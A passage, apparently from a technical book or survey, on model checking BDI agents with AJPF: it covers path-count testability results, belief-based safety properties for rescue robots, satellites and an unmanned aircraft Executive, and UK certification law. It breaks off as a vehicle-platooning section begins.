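Checking even two robots can take hours, which raises the question of whether thorough testing would be enough. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, calculated how many paths a tester would have to cover. They represented a program as a tree in which each goal branches into the plans that could achieve it, and each plan into its subgoals. A goal needs only one of its plans to succeed, but a plan needs all its subgoals to be achieved. Any action can fail, and when one does, the agent drops the current plan and tries another, as on many BDI platforms. The goal fails only when every plan has failed.

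The smallest interesting case is a goal with two plans, each with one action, a or b. If actions cannot fail, there are two paths. If they can, there are four successful paths (a, b, a failing and then b, b failing and then a) and two failed ones, one for each order in which both actions fail.

More generally, if each of the two plans has s successful and f failed paths, the goal has 2s(1 + f) successful paths. The agent can start with either plan, which either succeeds at once or fails in one of f ways before the other one succeeds. The goal also has 2f² failed paths. These numbers feed into the plans one level up, so they grow very quickly. In the following trees, every goal has two plans, and every plan above the bottom level has two subgoals with one action before, between and after them:

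| Levels of goals | Successful paths if nothing fails | Successful paths with failures | Failed paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 1,024 | 1,922 |
| 3 | 128 | 6.3 trillion | 18 trillion |

The three-level tree contains only 62 actions. An ordinary program with 62 statements and no loops has at most about 7 billion paths, and usually far fewer. To check the model, Winikoff and Cranefield programmed two small trees in JACK, a commercial BDI platform, and got exactly the paths they had predicted. They also analysed the published design of a workflow system at the carmaker Daimler. The design has 57 goals and between 10¹² and 3×10²⁰ successful paths, depending on how many actions one assumes in each plan.

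Retrying makes agents harder to test but much more reliable. In a tree with three levels, three plans per goal and three subgoals per plan, an agent whose actions each fail 5% of the time misses its main goal 72% of the time without retrying and 0.8% of the time with it. So there are a great many failed paths, but each is so unlikely that random testing would rarely find it.

The totals are high partly because Winikoff and Cranefield let the agent try its plans in any order, since different plans may be applicable at different times. With a fixed order, the same method gives about 12.5 million successful paths for the three-level tree instead of 6.3 trillion. But they left out different data values and agents that pursue several goals at once, both of which would add to the number of cases.

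Covering every path is also a very strict standard. *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) requires only that the tests take every branch at least once. By that standard, the same tree of 62 actions needs 141 tests, which is quite feasible. A comparable ordinary program with a realistic number of error handlers needs at most 122. BDI programs needed more tests in three of the four sizes Winikoff compared, so they are still mostly harder to test.

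However, covering every branch is generally regarded as the minimum, and it does little to test how earlier events affect later ones. The rubble robot lifted in the wrong square because an alarm sounded after it found rubble but before it lifted the rubble. A set of tests could cover every branch of that program without producing this sequence.

These results favour proof over testing, but only for programs small enough to check. A model checker merges paths that lead to the same state, so it does not have to examine trillions of paths one at a time. Twenty yes-or-no events in a row produce about a million paths, but only a few dozen states if the agent keeps no record of the events. If it remembers each outcome, the paths lead to different states and most of the advantage disappears. Winikoff and Cranefield call model checking promising but still limited to quite small systems, citing the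 2012 paper on AJPF as their example. None of this shows that AJPF could check the Daimler workflow.

### Maintenance today

Researchers still maintain AJPF, mostly with money from research grants. When Dennis (2018) described the software in *The MCAPL Framework including the Agent Infrastructure Layer and Agent Java Pathfinder*, its development was part of a British project called Verifiable Autonomy. The University of Liverpool published *The MCAPL Framework* in 2018, and the University of Manchester has since published under the same title in 2021 and July 2024. The code is now on GitHub, in a repository that includes AJPF, AIL, Gwendolen and GOAL, along with later additions such as a version of Gwendolen for ethical reasoning and tools for verifying agents written in BDIPython.

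AJPF also depends on a separate team to keep JPF up to date with Java. Google Summer of Code's *The JPF team* lists a 2024 student project to support Java 17, released three years earlier.

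## Rescue robots and satellites: proving what an agent chooses given what it believes

An auction consists entirely of software, so a model checker can include all of it. A satellite also has fuel lines, sensors and an orbit, and no checker can examine everything these might do. Dennis and colleagues, a team of computer scientists and control engineers, dealt with this by changing the requirement. An ordinary safety requirement has the form □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. They replace it with

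□B¬bad

which they read as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". In the same way, ◇good becomes ◇B good: the agent eventually believes that something good has happened. Both new properties are about the agent's memory, so AJPF can check them without a model of the physical world.

But the proof no longer rules out harm, because an agent with a faulty sensor can satisfy the property while something bad happens. Dennis and colleagues accept this and say that their guarantees cover the system's decisions, not its effects. Properties of this kind are still in use. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* gives the example that an agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location.

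### Why check beliefs?

Dennis, Fisher and Webster defended the idea in a 2013 article. Their practical reason is that nobody can model the world exactly. A proof that uses an approximate model depends on assumptions in the model's code, and even the people who wrote the code may not notice them all.

They also argue that we judge people this way. We say that someone acted safely if they considered the information they had and competently chose the safest option. When authorities certify an aircraft, they usually assume that the pilot will try to keep it safe, and don't examine the pilot's choices further. With a BDI agent, engineers can prove that the agent will try to keep the aircraft safe instead of assuming it.

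The approach also distinguishes accidental from deliberate harm. Dennis, Fisher and Webster express this as B(φ → ◇bad) → □¬Iφ, meaning that if the agent believes achieving φ would eventually lead to something bad, it never intends φ. The distinction requires beliefs that a checker can look up. Gwendolen agents have these, but language models may not.

AJPF cannot check that formula as written, because its operator B applies only to plain facts, not to predictions such as "φ leads to something bad". The agents in these cases mostly store facts about the present. Their programmers worked out which actions would be dangerous in which situations and wrote the result into the plans' guards. AJPF then checks whether the agent's actions fit the facts in its memory, which is much narrower than checking whether the agent intends harm.

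The same limit affects □B¬bad itself. AJPF doesn't accept B¬bad directly, so a property has to use either □¬B bad or a stricter condition, that the agent must hold a positive belief, such as `safe`, before it does anything risky. An agent whose sensors have all failed satisfies □¬B bad because it never believes that something bad is happening, even though it doesn't believe that all is well.

Dennis and colleagues took the stricter option for a car with adaptive cruise control. AJPF explored 7,127 states in just under seven minutes and proved that the agent accelerates only when it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. Loos, Platzer and Nistor had already found a formula for the safe distance and proved that cars do not collide if the one behind brakes whenever it is closer than that. AJPF's result covers only part of this rule. The agent has a plan for braking, but the checked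 property is only about accelerating, so a car that kept its speed while too close would satisfy it.

### From sensor readings to a list of percepts

To check an agent against everything it might perceive, one first needs a complete list of its possible percepts. The satellites' software makes this fairly easy. A conventional controller fires the thrusters, and a separate program calculates routes. Both work with numbers, such as a fuel pressure of 65.3, whereas the Gwendolen agent works with facts, such as "a thruster is broken". The component that translates between them is the abstraction engine, for which Dennis, Fisher and colleagues had earlier worked out an architecture. One of its plans, from the code that Dennis and colleagues published, is, slightly tidied:

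`+thruster(X,L1,L2,P,C,V) : {B thruster_bank_line(X,N,L), ~B broken(X), P < 1} ← +shared(broken(X))`

When a new reading arrives from thruster X, the abstraction engine checks the reported pressure P in the thruster's output fuel line. If P is below 1, the engine adds `broken(X)` to a set of shared beliefs. The agent receives `broken(X)` as a percept but never receives the pressure itself.

Every fact that the abstraction engine can pass on has to appear somewhere in its code, so the team could read off the list:

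- `close_to(Pos)`: the satellite is close to position Pos.
- `broken(X)`: thruster X is broken.
- `thruster_bank_line(X,B,L)`: thruster X is using bank B and fuel line L.
- `get_close_to(Pos,P)`: P is a route to position Pos.

There are eight possible positions, three thrusters, two banks and two fuel lines. Even with a single placeholder for the route name, that makes 31 percepts, each present or absent, so the agent could receive any of about two billion combinations after every action. The team had to restrict each check to a few percepts, which it listed beside each result. It chose these percepts by hand, and writes that automating this step would help ensure that nobody overlooks an input.

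During checking, a random environment of the kind the MCAPL manual recommends replaces everything outside the agent. After each action, AJPF tries every combination of the chosen percepts, so it covers runs where the action works and runs where it fails. It also covers some odd combinations, such as the driver braking and accelerating at the same time in the cruise control example. Dennis and colleagues point out that a faulty sensor might report this, so it is debatable whether such cases are impossible.

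Most "eventually" properties are false in such an environment, as in the manual's motorway example, so the last step is to add assumptions about the world as premises. AJPF checks a property of the form ψ → φ, where ψ might be that every route the satellite follows takes it to its destination. If engineers can establish ψ with their own methods, φ follows for the agent and the thrusters together. This is assume-guarantee reasoning, in which one proves that a component works under stated assumptions about the others, then proves those assumptions separately. It needs care when the assumptions are circular, meaning that the proof for component A relies on B working correctly and the proof for B relies on A.

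### A search on nine squares

The rescue robot searches a 3 by 3 grid, on which there is at most one person, buried in rubble. Its sensor reports `human` if the person is in the same square as the robot. The robot's goal is `leave`, and its program works as follows:

- In a square without a person, the robot marks the square as empty and moves to one it hasn't checked.
- If it sees a person, it records `found` and sends the location to a second robot, which can lift rubble.
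- A reasoning rule makes `area_empty` true once the robot has marked every square as empty. The robot can then leave.

The only percept is `human`, so AJPF has just two options each time: the robot sees a person or it doesn't. The team first checked that the robot never gives up early:

□(B(s, leave) → (B(s, found) ∨ B(s, area_empty)))

That is, whenever the searching robot s believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. AJPF proved this in 31 seconds, exploring 52 states. On a 6 by 6 grid, the check explored only 187 states but took 14 minutes, because Gwendolen was slow to work out which squares were still unchecked.

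A second property says that the search is complete:

□¬B(s, human) → (◇B(s, at(0,0)) ∧ ◇B(s, at(0,1)) ∧ … ∧ ◇B(s, at(2,2)))

If the robot never believes it sees a person, then for each of the nine squares it eventually believes that it is there. (The paper also prints a version in which □ covers the whole formula. That version would require the robot to keep returning to squares it has already checked, which it does not do. The team used the version above in the proof that follows.)

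So far everything is about beliefs. To prove that the robot actually finds the person, Dennis and colleagues add three premises:

- **Sensors:** at all times, the robot believes it sees a person if and only if they are in the same square.
- **Motors:** at all times, the robot believes it is in a given square if and only if it is there.
- **Person:** there is one square in which the person always stays.

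Suppose the person is in square (1,2). If the robot ever believes it sees a person, the sensor premise implies that they are in the same square, so the robot has found the person. Now suppose the robot never believes this. The completeness property then implies that it eventually believes it is at (1,2), and the motor premise implies that it really is there, in the same square as the person. But then the sensor premise implies that the robot believes it sees a person, which is a contradiction. The robot therefore finds the person. The same argument works for the other eight squares, and an automatic theorem prover, the Logics Workbench, confirmed the result for the whole grid.

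The proof fails if the person can move. Suppose the person is in (0,1) while the robot checks (0,0), and crawls into (0,0) as soon as the robot has moved on. The robot then finds (0,1) empty, checks the remaining squares, concludes that the area is empty and leaves. The person is still under the rubble, even though the robot's sensors and motors worked perfectly and both belief properties hold on this run. The step "and so is the person" in the contradiction above fails because the robot reaches every square, but never while the person is there.

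Taken literally, the motor premise is false for a moment during every move, even if the motors are perfect. The robot doesn't sense its location, and its plans add the belief that it is in the next square before they issue the command to move. Readers can find this problem because the premise is written down. Dennis and colleagues warn that handling location this way would be dangerous in practice, and say they did it to keep the example simple. A realistic version would need a location sensor, or a weaker premise that tolerates the delay.

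### Adding a second robot

The team checked the searching robot s and the lifting robot l separately, supplying both messages and percepts at random. AJPF proved that if s believes it has found someone, it eventually believes it has sent a message to l. It also proved that if l receives such a message, it eventually believes the person is free. If every message arrives, these results together imply that whenever s believes it has found someone, l eventually believes the person is free. The separate checks took 25 seconds and explored 80 states in total. Checking both robots together, with the same premise about messages, took 78 seconds and explored 254 states.

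This lifter assumes that the person is free once it has done its work. A more careful version keeps lifting rubble until its sensors report that the area is clear. Nobody can prove that this version eventually believes the person is free, because its sensors may never report that the area is clear. AJPF could still prove that once the lifter believes there is a person at some location, it eventually either intends to free them or believes they are free. If we also assume that whenever it has this intention it eventually believes the rubble is clear, it follows that once the lifter believes there is a person at some location, it eventually believes they are free.

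### Satellites that fly in formation

The team wrote the rescue robot program to illustrate the method. The satellite software came from a separate project, and its developers had not planned to verify it. It was meant to move four satellites in low Earth orbit into a line or a square. Each satellite circles the Earth in about 90 minutes and is in view of a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes of each pass, so the satellite has to handle most faults by itself. It has a thruster for each axis (x, y and z), and each thruster has a spare fuel line.

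For a single satellite that has to take the middle position in a line, Dennis and colleagues used two main premises. "Planning succeeds" means that whenever the agent asks for a route, it eventually believes it has one. "Execution succeeds" means that whenever it follows the route, it eventually believes it is in position. The table shows what they could prove with these premises:

| Thrusters that can break | Extra premises | Conclusion | States | Time |
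|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | the agent eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| x | switching fuel lines repairs x, and x never forces an abort | the same | 2,754 | 9 min 4 s |
| x, y and z | none | the agent eventually believes it is holding its position, or it believes a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| x, y and z | the same two premises for each thruster | the agent eventually believes it is holding its position | could not build the automaton | – |

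(The 10 seconds come from the preprint. The journal version gives 12.)

The longest check produced a rather weak result, because a single broken thruster satisfies the conclusion whatever the agent does next. The check in the last row would have been much more useful, but it failed because of its premises. AJPF has to build an automaton for the whole property, including the premises, and such automata can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. Three breakable thrusters require eight premises instead of four. A check can therefore become too large either because it assumes little about the world, which leaves the agent with more possible inputs, or because it assumes more, which makes the property longer.

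The two main premises also depend on the agent's own program, although Dennis and colleagues describe them as assumptions about the environment. After the percept `close_to` arrives, the agent's own plan adds the belief that it is in position. If a bug prevented this, the premise that the agent believes it is in position would be false on that run, so the implication would be true and AJPF would report no error. With a premise about `close_to` instead, AJPF would have checked this step too.

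A separate leader agent assigns the four satellites their positions. It receives only messages, and the team identified the possible messages by looking for `send` instructions in the other agents' code. AJPF proved that if every satellite eventually reports that it is in place, the leader eventually believes the line is complete. It also proved that a satellite sends this report only if it believes it is holding its assigned position. The most demanding check, in which the satellites form a square and then a line, took 65 minutes. To save time, the team left thruster faults out of all the checks with several satellites.

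It is easy to write a formula that doesn't match the intended property, as one of the leader's properties shows. Stated in words, the property is that the leader never believes it has assigned a satellite to two positions at once. The printed formula requires only that if satellite 1 has the left position, it does not have both the middle and the right. A leader that had assigned it to the left and the middle would satisfy this. Replacing "and" with "or" would fix the formula, and the next property in the paper does use "or".

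### Plans that were missing after testing

The satellite software had passed a good deal of testing before anyone model checked it. In *Agent Control of Cooperating Satellites*, Lincoln, Veres and colleagues describe running it on simulated satellites and on hardware in a laboratory at Southampton. In simulation, a "gremlin" agent inserted hardware faults at chosen moments. In the laboratory, the researchers physically pushed the model satellites off course to see whether they would recover.

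Model checking then exposed situations for which the agent had no suitable plan. In one, a thruster breaks after the agent has aborted its manoeuvre. In another, the agent learns that a thruster it repaired has broken again. Gwendolen discards the event created by a new belief if no plan matches it, so the agent could have carried on without responding to the failure. The team added plans for both situations. For example, if a repaired thruster fails again, the satellite now gives up the manoeuvre and informs the leader.

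The repeated fault is realistic, although a random environment also produces sequences that would never occur in orbit. When the agent requests the spare fuel line, the abstraction engine sets the valves, waits, then withdraws the belief that the thruster is broken. If the pressure is still too low, the next reading restores the belief. According to Dennis and colleagues, the missing plans mattered when information changed particularly fast. A tester who inserts one fault and watches the recovery is unlikely to see information change that fast.

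Dennis, Fisher and Webster report another bug from the satellite work. A satellite ordered elsewhere while recovering from a broken fuel line could end up trying to reach two places at once. They found the bug when AJPF failed to verify that the satellite always gets back on its path. These bugs are the best evidence for the method, because all of them were mistakes in the agent's reasoning and finding them required no model of orbital mechanics.

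### When the beliefs are wrong

Dennis, Fisher and Webster say that a robot does nothing incorrect if it leaves a person under the rubble because its sensor missed them, since it made the best decision it could with the information it had. They treat the accuracy of an agent's beliefs as a separate question, which needs other methods. That division is reasonable as long as someone also checks the beliefs. In the satellites, their accuracy depends heavily on the abstraction engine, which AJPF did not check. The engine counts a thruster with an output pressure of 1.1 as working. If the threshold is too low, the agent will believe that a faulty thruster works, and its choices will be correct given that belief even as the satellite drifts out of formation.

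The comparison with people is incomplete, because we also blame people for not knowing something they should have checked. A driver who changes lanes without checking the mirror is at fault even with no belief about the car alongside. If □¬B bad is the only requirement, an agent can satisfy it more easily by having fewer sensors. Belief properties can express a duty to look, but someone has to write them. The rescue robot's second property expresses one by requiring the robot to visit every square before it gives up. Requiring a positive belief such as `safe` also helps.

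The premises are another weak point because each must hold without exception. Dennis and colleagues concede that nobody could guarantee that a satellite always reaches its destination. If it fails once, the premise is false and the theorem no longer applies. Nobody may notice unless something monitors the premises during operation. The researchers would prefer theorems of the form "if sensor data is correct 98% of the time and actions succeed 98% of the time, the agent avoids believing it is in a bad state 97% of the time", but at the time they had only begun to connect AJPF to PRISM, a model checker that handles probabilities.

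Deliberate deception is harder to deal with. Dennis and colleagues explicitly exclude it. Their list of messages comes from the code of cooperating agents, so it does not cover unknown senders, corrupted messages or malicious agents that contradict one another. A longer list would not fully solve the problem. An attacker could report, in the usual format, that all four satellites are in place. The leader would then believe that the line is complete, as the proved property requires, even if the satellites were somewhere else. A belief-relative proof covers only what an agent does given its beliefs, so an attacker who can choose those beliefs can steer the agent without violating the property.

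## Unmanned aircraft checked against the Rules of the Air

An aircraft has to obey rules that a regulator sets, whereas the satellites' developers chose their own requirements. The regulator also has to approve, or certify, the aircraft before it can fly in civil airspace. Regulators normally assume a competent pilot when they certify an aircraft, but an unmanned aircraft may have nobody at the controls, so its manufacturer also has to show that the software making the pilot's decisions is safe.

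*Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Webster, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) proposed comparing an unmanned aircraft's decision-making software with a human pilot to help certify it. Regulators already knew how to certify airframes and autopilots, so the main new component was the agent that makes the decisions. Human behaviour is hard to analyse in general, but pilots have a written standard, the Rules of the Air. If a model checker could prove that the agent's choices always conform to these rules, the manufacturer could give the proof to the regulator as one piece of evidence. Webster and colleagues stressed that the proof would not be enough for certification.

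### Three rules to start with

The UK's Rules of the Air ran to about 15,000 words. Many of them are ambiguous or depend on notions such as likelihood and the other pilot's intentions. The team began with three fairly clear ones:

- Two aircraft that approach each other head-on must both turn right.
- Near an aerodrome, an aircraft must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise.
- An aircraft must not taxi without permission.

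Two versions of a simple aircraft controller, one written in Promela for Spin and the other as a Gwendolen agent with 44 plans for AJPF, satisfied all three rules checked. Spin took milliseconds to check each rule, while AJPF took minutes or hours.

For the Gwendolen agent, called `exec`, the head-on rule became

□(B(exec, objectIsApproaching) → B(exec, direction(right)))

A program could satisfy this property while ignoring the sensor and flying straight on. In the published plans, the sensor's warning arrives as a different belief, and the agent adds the belief `objectIsApproaching` only after it has set its direction to the right. A program that ignored the sensor would never add `objectIsApproaching`. The property does require the agent to keep its direction set to the right for as long as it holds that belief. Checking the property caught an error the team had inserted on purpose, which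 made the agent turn right to avoid an object and then left again to follow its route.

A good pilot sometimes breaks the head-on rule. If the other aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and turning right would then make a collision more likely. The team added plans for turning left in this case, which made the original property false. They replaced it with three properties, for when the agent believes the other aircraft intends to turn right, intends to turn left, or has an unknown intention. The agent satisfied all three. But someone has to anticipate each exception of this kind and write a separate plan and formula for it.

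### The Executive

In a larger study in 2014, *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues built a simulated aircraft called VEC123. A Gwendolen agent, the Executive, makes the high-level decisions, such as when to taxi and which route to accept. A conventional flight control system works out how to move the controls.

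A mission consists of flight phases. The aircraft waits at the ramp (the parking area), taxis, holds before the runway, lines up, takes off, cruises, approaches its destination, lands and taxis to the ramp there. A further phase, "emergency avoid", applies when another aircraft gets in the way.

The Executive gets its information from seven subsystems: air traffic control, a detect-and-avoid sensor, reports on weather and closed airspace, fuel, navigation, a route planner and the vehicle's condition. It polls them, checking each one in turn for new information. Polling keeps the subsystems from overwhelming the Executive with messages and reduces the number of states AJPF has to search, because information arrives from only one subsystem at a time.

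The team wrote 23 properties for this agent. Seven come from the Rules of the Air, and fifteen come from interviews with experts about airmanship, the conduct expected of a competent pilot beyond the written rules. The last is a numerical version of a rule about keeping 500 feet away from others. Some of the airmanship properties state things a human would not need to be told. For example, one requires the Executive to stop trying to complete its mission once it believes the mission is complete.

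### What the formulas leave out

Each property comes with a note on why the formula is an adequate translation of the requirement. These notes contain many of the assumptions:

| Requirement, in short | Formula | What has to be true for the translation to work |
|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft meeting head-on must both turn right | □(B(exec, intruderAircraft) → ◇B(exec, flightPhase(emergencyAvoid))) | The sensor detects the intruder, the planner chooses a route to the right and around it, and the flight control system follows that route |
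| An aircraft must not taxi without permission | □(B(exec, taxying) → B(exec, taxiClearanceGiven)) | The planner produces only routes that the clearance covers, and the flight control system does not, for example, take off when it should taxi |
| The commander must pay attention to air traffic control | □◇B(exec, polled(atc)) | The radio subsystem passes on every new instruction when the Executive polls it, and the Executive regularly deletes its belief that it has done so |

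The combination □◇ in the last row means "again and again, without end". If the Executive never deleted `polled(atc)`, a single poll at the start would make the formula true. Even with the deletions, the formula only requires the Executive to keep asking, so an agent that kept asking for instructions and ignored them would satisfy it.

The requirement to check the fuel before taxiing has a similar gap. Its formula only requires the Executive to have some belief about the fuel level when it tells the planner to start the taxi route, so the formula holds even if the Executive believes the tank is nearly empty.

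A translation can also be stricter than the law. One rule forbids an aircraft from setting off for certain aerodromes if it cannot contact them by radio and the forecast there is bad. Under the formula, if these conditions ever hold while the Executive is waiting at the ramp, it must stay in that phase forever, even if the weather later clears. This is safe, but a human pilot would eventually take off.

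### Three collision rules, one formula

The formula in the first row of the table appears three times among the 23 properties. It also represents the commander's duty to take "all possible measures" against a collision, even when air traffic control has given clearance, and the rule against flying so close to another aircraft as to create a danger of collision.

Webster and colleagues justify this by the aircraft's design. When an intruder appears, the Executive can only switch to the emergency phase. The planner and the flight control system do everything else, so switching covers "all possible measures" available to the Executive. The formula also fits the words about clearance well, because it has no condition about clearance and the proof therefore covers runs with and without clearance.

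Still, the three rules differ in ways that the formula doesn't capture. The formula doesn't specify a direction, so the proof would still hold if the planner always turned left. In the 2011 version, the agent chose the direction itself, and the property included it. A more realistic division of labour later made the planner responsible for turning right, and AJPF did not check the planner. The formula also sets no deadline, so switching to the emergency phase after the collision would satisfy it.

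So these three properties give a regulator one piece of evidence about one decision. The argument from design also has the awkward consequence that it is easier to prove an agent takes every possible measure when the agent has fewer options.

### A fuel reading that stayed in memory

The team first tested the Executive in a flight simulator, in an encounter with another aircraft, and then checked it with AJPF. Most properties held, but some failed. The one they describe in detail is

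□(B(exec, fuel(level,L,N)) → ◇¬B(exec, fuel(level,L,N)))

Here L is the fuel level in litres and N is the number of the message that reported it. The property requires the Executive to eventually delete every belief it has about its fuel level. AJPF reported a violation after 5 minutes and 41 seconds and only 28 states.

To find the cause, the team ran the check again in a mode that prints the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions at every stage. In the state that caused the error, the Executive believed it was waiting at the ramp at Sumburgh, its destination. The flight was over, but the Executive's memory still contained `fuel(level,200,2)`, a report of 200 litres from the second fuel message.

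The team first suspected the plans for approach and landing, since the Executive checks its fuel for the last time there. But one of those plans did delete a fuel belief. They then went through the whole program and found three points at which the Executive receives a fuel report: before it taxis out, before its approach, and before it taxis to the ramp at the destination. Only two of these had a matching deletion. The missing one was at the very start of the mission. (The leftover belief came from the second message, not the first, probably because a later deletion step matched the older of two beliefs and removed that one.)

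The repair was a single step, `-fuel(level,F,N)`, in the plan that asks the planner for a flight route. AJPF then confirmed the property in just under two hours, with 365 states.

A leftover fuel reading is dangerous because the Executive adds each new report to its beliefs without replacing the old ones. It can therefore believe at the same time that it has 200 litres and that it has 40. A guard such as `B fuel(level,F,N)` is true for either belief, and the interpreter may fill in F from the wrong one. The Executive could then accept a route for which it doesn't have enough fuel.

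The simulator tests missed the bug because the aircraft always had plenty of fuel, so both readings led to the same decision. Webster and colleagues suggest that a test might have found it if the aircraft had been minutes from Sumburgh without enough fuel to land there. A tester would have had to think of that situation. The property failed regardless of the amount of fuel because it concerns what stays in memory.

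The property about deleting old fuel readings does not come from the Rules of the Air, and it makes sense only to someone who knows how Gwendolen stores beliefs. It is also slightly weaker than safety requires, because "eventually" allows a new reading to arrive before the Executive deletes the old one, and the Executive could hold both for a while. A property that forbids holding two different fuel levels at the same time would address the danger directly.

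### Keeping 500 feet away

Another rule forbids flying closer than 500 feet to any person, vessel, vehicle or structure. The team first translated it like the collision rules: if, during flight, the sensor warns that another aircraft might come within 500 feet, the Executive eventually switches to the emergency phase. The number 500 appears only in the name of the warning, `alert500`. The environment model has no positions or speeds, so it cannot represent distances.

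To check the distance itself, they wrote a second environment model with headings, speeds, latitudes and longitudes, and reduced the Executive to the plans it needs for avoiding other aircraft. In this model, one intruder flies straight at VEC123 at the same altitude and never changes course. When it comes within the sensor's range of 20,000 feet (6,096 metres), the Executive switches to the emergency phase and the aircraft turns right. Once the intruder is out of range, it turns back. The property was

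□¬B(exec, separationUnsafe)

The environment model adds the belief `separationUnsafe` exactly when the distance falls below 500 feet, so the belief is always correct within the model. The agent therefore cannot satisfy the property by failing to notice the danger, as an agent could in the satellite example.

With a fixed sensor range, there was only one run to check. Webster and colleagues argue that this is still more than a test, because AJPF examines the property at every step and reports how any error came about. That makes it a very thorough test of one case. They then let AJPF vary the sensor's range from 5,096 to 6,096 metres in one-metre steps, and the property held in all 1,001 cases. *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation*, an earlier account of the experiment by Webster, Cameron and colleagues, also gives the closest approach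 as 944 feet with the shortest range and 1,129 feet with the longest.

The flight simulator, which models the aircraft's movement in much more detail, gave only 820 feet for the longest range. The team traced part of the difference to the turns. In the checked model, the aircraft changed its heading from 0° to 10.6° in an instant, whereas in the simulator it turned at 0.83° per second. With this turn rate added, the closest approach in the model fell to 929 feet:

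| Model, with a sensor range of 20,000 feet | Closest approach | Difference from the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Checked model, instant turns | 1,129 ft | 309 ft |
| Checked model, with turn rate | 929 ft | 109 ft |
| Flight simulator | 820 ft | – |

AJPF confirmed the property again for all 1,001 ranges. The remaining 109 feet may be due to the time the aircraft takes to roll into a turn, which the team did not model.

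Both versions of the checked model were too optimistic, which is more dangerous than being too pessimistic. If the simulator's result were also 309 feet lower at the shortest sensor range, the aircraft would pass at about 635 feet instead of 944, which is still legal but leaves a much smaller margin. The proof did not reveal this problem, and the team noticed it only because they had a simulator to compare the model with.

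### More realism, fewer situations

Webster and colleagues explain that a more realistic environment model does not always give a more reliable proof. Suppose a sensor reports to the Executive only whether an aircraft is approaching head-on. AJPF can try both possibilities every time, which covers every input the Executive could receive from this sensor. Adding positions and speeds to the model cannot produce more inputs, but it can remove some. If no intruder in the realistic model approaches head-on, AJPF never checks the plans for that case.

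A property about distance has no meaning without positions and speeds. The first check of the 500-foot rule leaves these out. It covers warnings in any order and at any time, but proves only that the Executive reacts to them. The second check includes positions and speeds and proves that the aircraft keeps its distance, but only for one intruder on one course.

Webster and colleagues recommend using several environment models with different levels of detail. One could also vary the intruder's speed, heading and starting point, the way they varied the sensor's range. The checker would still try only selected values from a continuous range. A general result needs a mathematical proof about the manoeuvre itself. Platzer and Clarke had proved that a different manoeuvre, a kind of roundabout that two aircraft fly together, never leads to a collision. Such a proof, combined with a proof that the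 agent always starts the manoeuvre in time, would come much closer to what the law requires.

### What regulators have made of it

Webster and colleagues presented their work as a proof of concept. They warned that before a regulator could accept AJPF's results, AJPF would have to go through tool qualification, a rigorous examination of whether a tool's output can be trusted. They were hopeful because DO-178C, a 2011 standard for aircraft software, pays more attention to formal methods than its predecessor did and has a supplement about them.

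UK regulators have probably rarely had to judge such a proof since then. The Law Commission's *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), a review of the law for the transport ministry and the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), notes that there are no certification specifications for uncrewed aircraft. International standards for certifying remotely piloted aircraft were due to apply from 26 November 2026. For aircraft that use more advanced AI, the Law Commission expects no approvals for at least a decade and considers it too early to recommend changes to certification.

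Under UK law, an aircraft is autonomous only if no remote pilot can intervene. Webster and colleagues assumed that a human could always take over from the Executive. VEC123 would therefore legally count as remotely piloted, and a person would remain responsible for the flight. The software would still need certification, like other equipment on board.

An agent like the Executive avoids some of the difficulties that worry regulators. The Law Commission's earlier consultation paper, *Aviation autonomy* (2024), gives the main reasons why AI is hard to certify: its behaviour is hard to predict and explain, it depends on its training data, and it may change as it learns. These reasons mostly concern machine learning. The Executive has no training data, its plans don't change during a flight, and anyone who knows Gwendolen can read them.

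Human discretion is a harder problem. A pilot may depart from the rules when this is "absolutely necessary in the interests of safety", and the Law Commission doubts that programmers can foresee every such situation. According to the Law Gazette, it cites the airliner that ditched in the Hudson River, saving all 155 people on board, as a case where a pilot was right to depart from the rules. The Law Commission thinks rules with exact numbers, such as minimum heights, should be easier to program, though Webster and colleagues found them harder to prove.

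Legal duties may also become closer to the kind of claim a model checker can support. At present, the operator of an autonomous aircraft in the "specific" category, for medium-risk flights, has to assign someone duties such as avoiding collisions, which is difficult when there is no pilot. The Law Commission recommends requiring the operator to use an aircraft that can perform these duties itself, which would make them requirements on the design. But a proof about the Executive's choices would cover only part of the duty to avoid any risk of collision with a crewed aircraft. The manufacturer would need separate evidence for the sensor, the planner and the flight controls.

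The rules may also change, in which case formulas translated from today's rules may have to be redone. The Law Commission found that many of the rules rely on human judgement or spoken communication and don't work for fully autonomous aircraft. It recommends a forum to consider how to adapt them.

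## Vehicle platoons: dividing one proof between two model checkers

A platoon, a line of vehicles that drive close together under partly automatic control, is harder to verify than a single aircraft. Its safety depends on several agents and on how long each step takes, and AJPF cannot represent time. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) therefore splits the proof between AJPF and Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks. It also proves a theorem that combines the two results into one about the whole platoon.

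### Joining a platoon

A professional driver drives the lead vehicle, and each of the others follows the one in front automatically. Suppose vehicle f3 wants to join in front of vehicle f1:

1. f3 asks the leader for the place.
2. If the platoon has room for another vehicle, the leader tells f1 to drop back. When f1 reports a gap of about 17 metres, the leader sends f3 its agreement.
3. f3's driver changes lane by hand.
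4. f3 switches its speed control to automatic and closes up on the vehicle ahead.
5. At less than 20 metres, f3 switches its steering to automatic as well and tells the leader that it has joined.
6. The leader tells f1 to close the gap to about 5 metres, then sends f3 a confirmation.

The leader handles one request at a time. The journal version, *Formal verification of autonomous vehicle platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2017), explains that if one vehicle dropped back to leave while the vehicle behind it made room for a newcomer, the platoon could end up with too much space between vehicles, or hit the newcomer while trying to close the gap.

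Each vehicle has a Gwendolen agent, an abstraction engine and conventional controllers, as the satellites did. The agent's plan for step 3, slightly shortened, is:

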